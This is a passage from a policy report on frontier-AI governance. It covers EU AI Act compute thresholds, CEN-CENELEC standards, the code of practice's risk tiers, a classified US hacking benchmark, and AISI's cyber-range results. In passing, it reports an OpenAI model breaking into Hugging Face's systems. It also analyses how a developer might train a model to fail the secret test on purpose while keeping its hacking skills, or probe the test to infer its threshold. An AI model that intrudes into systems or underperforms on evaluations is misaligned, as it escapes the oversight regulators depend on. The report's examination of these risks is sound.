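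The laws also don't require developers to publish a model's training compute. In Europe, developers report it to the Commission to two significant figures and describe their method. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the Act doesn't require the list to include their compute, and the Commission must protect trade secrets. SB 53 doesn't require developers to include training compute in their public reports.

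An outsider can still roughly estimate training compute from reports about a company's chips. If a developer used 100,000 of the chips in the Commission's example for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their top speed, the total would be about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. But the outsider might be wrong by a factor of 2 about the number of chips, and by a factor of 1.5 each about the time and the speed. If all three errors went the same way, the estimate would be out by a factor of 4.5, so the true figure could be from 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

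Even the lowest of these figures is far above the European threshold of 10^25, so the outsider could be confident that the model had crossed it. The outsider could not tell from the same estimate whether the model had crossed California's threshold of 10^26. In 2026, outsiders with good information about the hardware can often place the largest closed models above 10^25. They cannot tell whether a closed model near either threshold has crossed it, and estimating compute has become harder because companies rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they do.

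In those closer cases, only the developer can apply the test unless an authority obtains the developer's records. The Commission can demand them, and it made its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq lists safety, security, monitoring, copyright and training data as the topics, and does not mention compute totals. A rough outside estimate could still be useful in Europe, since the scientific panel needs only a well-reasoned suspicion to send an alert. California and New York give outside experts no comparable role.

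## European standards and the code of practice for AI models

Legislators wrote the 10^25 FLOP threshold into the AI Act but left most other technical detail to others. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must reduce its risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that explain what these duties mean in practice, and the largest general-purpose models have a separate code of practice. The main draft standard on risk and the code both require companies to set risk limits but let them choose what those limits are.

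### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Türkiye and the United Kingdom. In June 2021 the two associations set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how the committee's drafts acquire legal effect. The normal route has five steps:

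1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request. It sent its first on AI in 2023 and a revised one, covering high-risk systems, in 2025.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft in JTC 21's working groups.
3. The national bodies open the draft to comments from anyone interested, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

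Only the last step creates the presumption of compliance.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law and review drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The Commission says it may refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but may not interfere with the technical content of one that meets it.

The Commission assesses standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. For some other laws the Commission hires consultants to do this work, but for AI it relies on its own staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of technical detail.

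The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It rejected the standard after concluding that its aims differed from the Act's and that the two defined "risk" differently.

If CEN and CENELEC fail to deliver standards or deliver inadequate ones, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications". These also give a presumption of compliance, and a company that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission could therefore set a number without waiting for JTC 21. It said in February that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. In the meantime it might issue guidance.

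### One standard in force and many late drafts

By early December 2026 the Official Journal had cited one AI Act standard, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its legal effect from 14 October. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A company that follows EN 18286 still has to show that its AI system is accurate, secure and acceptably safe.

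Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of progress on the Act. The table shows EN 18286 and three important drafts, marked with the prefix "pr".

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | quality management | published and cited in the Official Journal |
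| prEN 18228 | risk management | draft of May 2026, sent out for enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | logging, transparency and human oversight | in development |
| prEN 18282 | cybersecurity | draft on sale, not yet cited |

The drafts are late, so CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure in October 2025. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 then deals with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry remained open to everyone. They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences.

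The members had good reason to worry. Suppose a commenter finds that a test in a draft gives the wrong answer, but most national bodies approve the draft anyway. CEN and CENELEC can then publish the standard with the faulty test and correct it later. The Commission might catch the error before citing the standard, but the commenter couldn't count on that. NIST, by contrast, promises to respond to comments on a draft before it issues the standard. EN 18286 seems to have taken the longer route, with a formal vote, because its catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June.

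Legislators responded to the delay by postponing the duties. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that late standards were one reason for the postponement, but the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. If JTC 21 misses those dates too, companies will have to show compliance without the standards, unless legislators intervene again.

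### A risk standard that leaves the limits to providers

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but, according to its scope, "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft specifies a procedure for managing risks to people, not "risk faced by organizations". The provider identifies how the system could cause harm, then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It compares the results with its own criteria, reduces any risks that don't meet them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable overall. The provider must also plan and report its tests and keep the records in a risk management file. Separate annexes deal with harm to fundamental rights and with the evidence behind the criteria.

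Suppose two companies sell software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should see first. One accepts 100 missed emergencies per million patients, and the other accepts 1,000. The draft has no figure that would rule out either limit. The second company would have to defend its choice against the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. If most of the industry also misses 1,000 per million, that might be a sufficient defence.

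One reasonable argument for this approach is that the same standard has to cover emergency triage, credit scoring and exam marking, and no single number would suit all three. Another is that interference with someone's privacy or right to a fair hearing is harder to count than a missed emergency. The drafters borrowed from EN ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to set criteria but lets them choose the levels. But medical device makers have had decades to develop shared expectations about tolerable failure rates, and AI companies mostly lack such expectations.

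The approach also fits poorly with the Commission's checklist. Letting each provider choose its limit leaves a good deal of room for arbitrary choices, although the requirement for objective evidence reduces it. The draft also has a clause on staff competence, while under the checklist requirements should concern the product and not the company. The Commission may ask for changes, or decide that the checklist, which was written for physical products, doesn't suit a risk-management procedure.

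prEN 18228 contains no risk parameter comparable to the 56-bit key length in DES. An assessor can check whether a provider set criteria, gave evidence for them and met them. To judge whether the criteria are strict enough, someone has to read each provider's risk file, whereas a single argument about the DES key length covered every user.

EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company manages its work, so it does not fill the gap. Other JTC 21 drafts may still set numbers for particular tests. Outsiders have to buy some of these drafts to read them. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), for example, offers the cybersecurity draft for download after purchase.

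### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC doesn't cover general-purpose models. Their developers can instead use a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 and later endorsed. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the Commission's AI Office, chaired the discussions and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. About a thousand participants contributed, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and invited written comments on each. They summarised their main changes as they went, which is less than NIST's promise to give a reason for every substantive change. Model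 developers also had separate workshops with the experts, so they had more chances than most participants to argue their case.

By August 2025 more than twenty companies had signed the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, mostly those above the 10^25 threshold. It names four dangers that every signatory must assess:

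- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each danger, the developer defines measurable "risk tiers", based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. The developer must include at least one tier that its current model has not reached. The code does not specify where any tier should begin.

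Two signatories can therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. Suppose one company's unacceptable tier for cyberattacks starts when a model succeeds in 50 per cent of a set of simulated break-ins, and another's starts at 80 per cent. A model that succeeds in 65 per cent would be unacceptable at the first company but not at the second. The companies may also use different simulations, and then their percentages are not comparable. The test is as much a part of the parameter set as the threshold, and the developer chooses both.

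The code is more specific about how a company should organise itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Developers must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report turns these duties into a detailed checklist, which an outsider with access could use to check whether anyone at the company is in charge of the risk limit, but not whether the limit is adequate.

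The AI Office can question a developer's risk tiers because signatories must send it their safety frameworks and reports on their models. The public gets summaries at most. Reviewing each developer's tiers gives the regulator more flexibility than enforcing one fixed threshold, which may be sensible while nobody agrees on how to measure these risks. But the regulator then has to persuade each company separately, usually in private, and the company knows its model better than the regulator does.

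### Who can object to a standard

The earliest objections come from inside JTC 21, where experts try to reach consensus. The national bodies that appoint them can comment on a draft and vote against it. EU law also gives a place in the process to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Some of them have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning.

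Anyone else can comment through a national body during the enquiry. A university researcher who finds a flaw can report it this way, but has no vote and cannot require a reply.

After the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it doesn't fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal ends the presumption of compliance, so companies have reason to take an objection seriously. But the Commission is judging a standard it has already approved, and our researcher would first have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

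Formal objections apply only to harmonised standards, so nobody can use one against a risk tier that a company sets for itself under the code of practice.

### James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made harmonised standards look more like law. The first, in October 2016, arose after James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, blamed a supplier's crushed stone for cracks in a building, and the Irish courts needed to know how to interpret the European standard for the stone. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

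For AI, this means that a national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret an unclear requirement in EN 18286. The ruling was about interpretation, not about having judges choose a better risk level. In its present form, prEN 18228 sets no risk level for the Court to interpret.

The second ruling, in March 2024, was about access to standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which earn money by selling their standards. The Court ruled against the Commission because people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law that affects them.

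The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards on request, which should now include EN 18286. In its reply to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, it argued that the ruling goes no further. It said that drafts, minutes, agendas and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Anjinho read the judgment more cautiously, noting in her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

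Under the Commission's interpretation, outsiders can obtain a finished standard but not the record of how the committee arrived at it. Participants in the 1976 DES workshops had much the same problem with the S-boxes. If a future AI standard sets a threshold, critics will be able to test whether it works but will have little evidence of why the committee chose it over the alternatives.

### The dispute over who sits on the committee

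Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied about 55 per cent of JTC 21's members. It later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's papers, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, sent the Commission detailed questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025).

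The Commission replied that it had no official statistics but cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the results. This seems to contradict the campaigners' figure, but the two counts may have covered different people or classified them differently. A self-employed consultant, for instance, could be an "independent" in one count and a consultant in the other.

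Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. That rule may help people speak freely, but it also keeps readers from finding out whether an expert who argued for a lenient test works for a company that has to pass it.

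The headcount is only a partial guide to influence, because drafting a standard takes years of meetings and a large company can pay an employee to attend them all. The Commission's evaluation of the system found that groups representing consumers, workers and others struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a shortage of expertise. They receive public money for their work on all standards, not only those for AI. The consumer group ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade union confederation €366,000.

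The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to banning people with conflicts, but the campaigners also asked for disclosure, which would let everybody stay. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

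In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC answered a question about openness. They cited their public rules and the enquiry, and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through channels such as a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These channels help people follow the work, but they do not show who wrote a particular requirement or what the alternatives were.

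Anjinho was not satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Most of the AI standards are still drafts, so the Commission has time to act before it cites them.

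## The classified American benchmark for frontier models

Companies that sign the European code of practice choose their own risk limits. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 requires federal agencies to set the limit for one danger, hacking, and both the limit and the test are classified. President Trump issued the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The order does not bind AI developers, so they can legally choose not to submit a model.

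### Who sets the threshold and who applies it

Published accounts differ on the agencies' roles. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) attributed the benchmark to the NSA alone. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described a consortium led by the NSA, and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) listed the Department of Commerce among the departments in charge. The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows.

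| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build and maintain the benchmark | the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) |
| Advise them | the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and Commerce (through NIST) |
| Make the "determination" | the director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others |
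| Choose trusted partners | developers and the federal government together |

The order doesn't name a leader for the three departments that build the benchmark. NIST, which ran the open competitions for AES and SHA-3, has only an advisory role. That role was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the signed text with a draft from May.

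The NSA director's power is less clear. One sentence of the order directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and the next gives "such a determination" to the director. Taken literally, this means the director sets the threshold. IAPS, a think tank, interpreted it to mean that the director decides whether each model is covered. The order names nobody else to decide on individual models, so the director may well do both. On either reading, the NSA helps build the test and its director makes the final decision on the threshold, on individual models, or on both.

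If a model passes the threshold, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. JURIST wrongly counted the 30 days back from public release. If a developer plans to give banks early access on 1 March, for example, the government's access can start on 30 January. The public may have to wait much longer, because the order does not limit how long partners can have the model before its public release. The May draft allowed the government 90 days, BGR reports, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

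### The framework that nobody has published

The agencies had until 1 August to define a covered frontier model and design a voluntary framework under which developers would submit their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Unlike the benchmark, the framework is not classified, but the White House had no plan to publish it, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

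Officials went through the framework with companies at a staff-level meeting on 4 August. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and they agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Microsoft. It is unclear how much influence the companies had beforehand. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

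A few details have leaked. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes sense if the aim is to test what the public will get, but it leaves out models that companies keep internal, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the government's existing evaluations, some of which may no longer be reported publicly. Officials told NIST's AI centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

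Companies outside the meeting had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. It also reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers especially need to know the terms because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

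The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. By then the administration had started a separate programme. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises about internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and gave it 120 days to report. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, said the force was considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

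On 3 December officials met the Accord's signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These auditors could check a company's own controls, but the announced terms do not give them access to the classified benchmark. Because the companies hire them, they are also less independent than a government assessor would be.

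### Whether voluntary review works as licensing

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Conner thinks the administration has created one anyway. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for a think tank close to the Democratic Party, he points to three events in the weeks after Trump signed the order:

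- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them away from the public.
- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

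Conner concedes that none of these steps alone amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His argument is about how developers will respond. OpenAI had seen the government take a rival's products off the market, so it had good reason to agree when officials asked for a delay.

Critics reply that the government has no legal power to insist. Just Security argued that a permit system would need a statute, and that courts would immediately block a system imposed without one. The export controls were also legally weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called export law a "strained fit" for AI models, partly because the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. On this view, a developer that doubts the government's authority can refuse and go to court.

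Conner has the stronger argument about June. Anthropic's models did become unavailable, whatever a court might have ruled later, and a company can lose its lead while it waits. But he goes too far in saying the export controls contradict the order, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises and leaves the government's powers under other laws untouched. All three events also happened before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of pressure on developers at the time, not of how the framework operates. Its terms might have eased that pressure or increased it, and outsiders can't tell which.

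A voluntary threshold can also become mandatory later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that section 3(c) ruled out an agency that approves AI models as others approve drugs, but that the benchmark provides the structure such an agency would need. California and New York took their compute threshold from a revoked federal order. They could hardly copy a classified number, but Congress could make the NSA's determination binding without the public seeing the test.

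### The case for a secret test

The case for secrecy is stronger for a hacking test than for most other tests. One of its tasks might be to break into a system through a flaw known to the NSA but not to the system's maker, and publishing that task would reveal the flaw to every hacker. Even a list of the kinds of attack in the test would help foreign hackers see which exploits the government can detect and guess which ones it would miss.

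Secrecy also stops developers from training a model on the test. A developer may want a low score, because designation brings delay, whereas the usual worry about a leaked benchmark is inflated scores. If the developer knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them and keep its hacking skills everywhere else.

This second protection weakens with use. If a developer has a private test whose scores closely follow the government's, it can submit a series of models of varying ability and use the verdicts to estimate the threshold. Each verdict of "above" or "below" could halve the range in which the threshold might lie, so seven verdicts could narrow it from 100 percentage points to less than one. Noise in real scores would make the estimate less precise, but companies that submit many models will still learn more about the threshold than those that submit one. The order also lets the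 agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which will give some companies more information.

Neither argument explains why the White House hasn't published the framework. It presumably covers how a developer submits a model, who may use the model and how the government protects it. Some details, such as where the government keeps the models, could help a thief, but officials could remove those and release the rest.

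### Errors that outsiders could not catch

The most detailed criticism of the process is Mingyan (Iris) Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026). Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake. Such a mistake could delay a harmless model and waste the government's time, or let a dangerous model be released without safeguards.

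Either error can occur without bad faith. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and the threshold is 60 per cent. A model whose long-run success rate is 57 per cent would score 60 or more about one time in five, by luck. A reviewer with access could see how many tasks the NSA uses and whether it repeats the test when the result is close, but a developer who receives only the verdict cannot. The order creates no enforceable rights, so the developer has no right of appeal under it. In Europe, by contrast, a developer can at least argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk.

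The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, which makes its combination of roles more awkward. A model that is good at finding software flaws could be useful to the agency, and designating the model is a way to get early access to it. The order allows the framework to restrict how the agency uses submitted models, but any such restrictions are among the unpublished terms.

Many of the people who build the models may not know the criteria either. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that developers without a security clearance could be denied access to them, and a critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* adds that most staff at AI companies have no clearance. An engineer might then have to make a model safer without knowing which of its abilities caused the problem.

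Tech Policy Press also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It further objects that the order offers no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. This last objection is correct for the classified benchmark but may be overstated for the unclassified framework, since agencies would need some other legal exemption to withhold all of it. Congress can also ask questions without authorization in the order. A Senate committee reviewed the NSA's part in DES in 1977, and several senators have already written to the administration about the framework. But the Senate committee kept its evidence classified, and the evidence from a review of the benchmark would probably stay classified too.

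### Who counts as a trusted partner

Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but there is no test for deciding who gets it. A bank that can use a new model to search its software for flaws before criminals have the model gains time to fix them, as well as an advantage over other banks. Conner imagines a worse case, in which the government secretly gives one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other's.

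Liu found a less dramatic precedent in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that CISA set up in 2021. CISA never published clear criteria for joining. The first members were mostly large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and CISA's advisory committee later urged it to explain how others could join.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners after taking public comments. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to guard the model, and logs of how it used the model. The public benefit of its access would have to match its commercial gain. A business relationship with the developer could not be the reason for choosing it. Liu estimates the cost at $2.5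 million, plus less than $1 million a year.

The arguments for keeping the benchmark secret hardly apply here. Knowing that a partner must keep logs does not help anyone attack a power grid, although a list of partners might show thieves where to look for an unreleased model. The criterion about matching benefit to gain would be hard to apply because there is no common unit for comparing a safer hospital with a bank's profits. If the criteria were published, a rejected hospital or utility could at least point to the requirement it believes it met.

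### Research centres as outside assessors

For the benchmark itself, Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres test the models. These are institutes that the government pays for and that universities or non-profit organisations usually run. She suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and staff who do classified work. Her process has five steps:

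1. The agencies named in the order develop the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Department of Defense (the Department of War in the order) assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report on its methods and results, and finds that the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined" on each standard.
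5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" verdict would suit a model like the one in the example above, whose score could fall on either side of the threshold by luck. The plan looks affordable. Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress lets the department use at such centres. She calls the staffing figure hypothetical because the department doesn't publish how many staff-years it assigns to each centre.

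The centres would be well protected from developers' influence. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so an AI company could not reward a lenient assessor with a contract. The panel that reviewed the Skipjack cipher in 1993 was less protected, because one of its five members worked for the company that planned to sell the phone.

The centres would be much less independent of the government. All four depend on sponsors that the order puts in charge of the benchmark, and the NSA belongs to the department that would pay for the tests. The centres must also disclose their activities fully to their sponsors. A centre that kept contradicting the NSA might worry about its next assignment. Liu admits that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", and that the GAO has criticised oversight failures and contracts awarded without competition. She replies that these problems concern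 cost and governance and do not much affect the quality of the technical work. This is a fair answer to doubts about competence, but it does not address the fear of losing a sponsor.

NIST's AI centre would be further from the NSA, but Liu doubts it has the money or staff to test enough models within 30 days. She also thinks, probably rightly, that the administration wants to keep authority with national security agencies.

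A more serious limit is that Liu's centres would only test models against the standard, though she complains that nobody outside can correct it. The same agencies would still choose the tasks and the threshold. Her model is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. But FedRAMP's rules are published, so other people can criticise them, whereas only the centres and the agencies could criticise the classified benchmark. The centres should therefore also review the benchmark before anyone uses it, with the power to record that a task is faulty or that the threshold has no good justification.

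Under Liu's plan, the centres' reports would go only to the government, so the public would still have no evidence that the process worked. Without revealing a task or an exploit, the centres could publish who did the testing, how many models they tested, how many verdicts were "undetermined", and how often the NSA director overruled them. They could publish the totals no more than once a year, because only a few companies submit models and a monthly figure could identify one of them. Publishing each model's distance from the threshold would be more informative, but developers could use it to work out where the threshold lies. Because the reports belong to the sponsor, the centres could publish even the yearly totals only if the department agreed in advance.

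## How an outsider could verify a parameter set for frontier AI

Even under Liu's plan, the public could not check the classified American test. An open test makes it easier to see what an outsider would need. Suppose a law said:

> A model is high-risk if it completes the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in at least half of ten runs.

The law in this example is hypothetical, but it uses a real simulation that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built to measure hacking ability. A model has to complete 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The parameter set consists of the simulation, the scoring rule (only a completed attack counts), the number of runs and the pass mark.

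To verify it, an outsider would need:

- the reasons for the pass mark
- evidence that the test items work
- access to the model
- results that someone else can repeat
- the right to publish the findings.

### Why half, and half of what

An attacker can often try more than once, so a threshold of 50 per cent success per run may be too high. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of runs has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). A 50 per cent threshold is easier to justify if the victim would notice the first failure and lock the attacker out, because then only the success rate of a single run matters. The simulation cannot show which case applies, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore warns in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it cannot say whether the model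 could break into well-defended systems.

A published rationale would have to state such assumptions so that others could challenge them. NIST has required reasons for cryptographic constants since 2016, but it has only voluntary draft guidance for AI benchmarks. According to Smith, the draft advises evaluators to record what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or by proxy.

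The scoring rule can matter as much as the threshold. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model completed the attack in three of ten runs, which is below the invented threshold. But it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. If the law used the average share of steps completed, the model would be high-risk on the same ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack, averaged 16 steps, or 50 per cent, and would be exactly at the threshold.

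The law also doesn't say how much computing power the model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A tester who wanted a lower score could set a lower limit. A complete parameter set would fix the token budget, the software tools the model can use and the exact version of the model.

### What ten runs can show

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed the attack in six of ten runs. The invented law would exempt the older version but classify the newer one as high-risk.

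Ten runs are too few to justify treating three successes differently from six, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both results include the pass mark. Such an interval is roughly the range of true success rates that fit a result. It runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes and from about 26 to 88 per cent for six.

The versions may not differ at this task. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The newer version is probably better, because it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the older one had failed. But the score on "The Last Ones" alone is weak evidence of that. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, while AISI's later post reported three of ten.

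The next table shows how often a model would reach the pass mark by true success rate.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching half in 10 runs | Chance of reaching half in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
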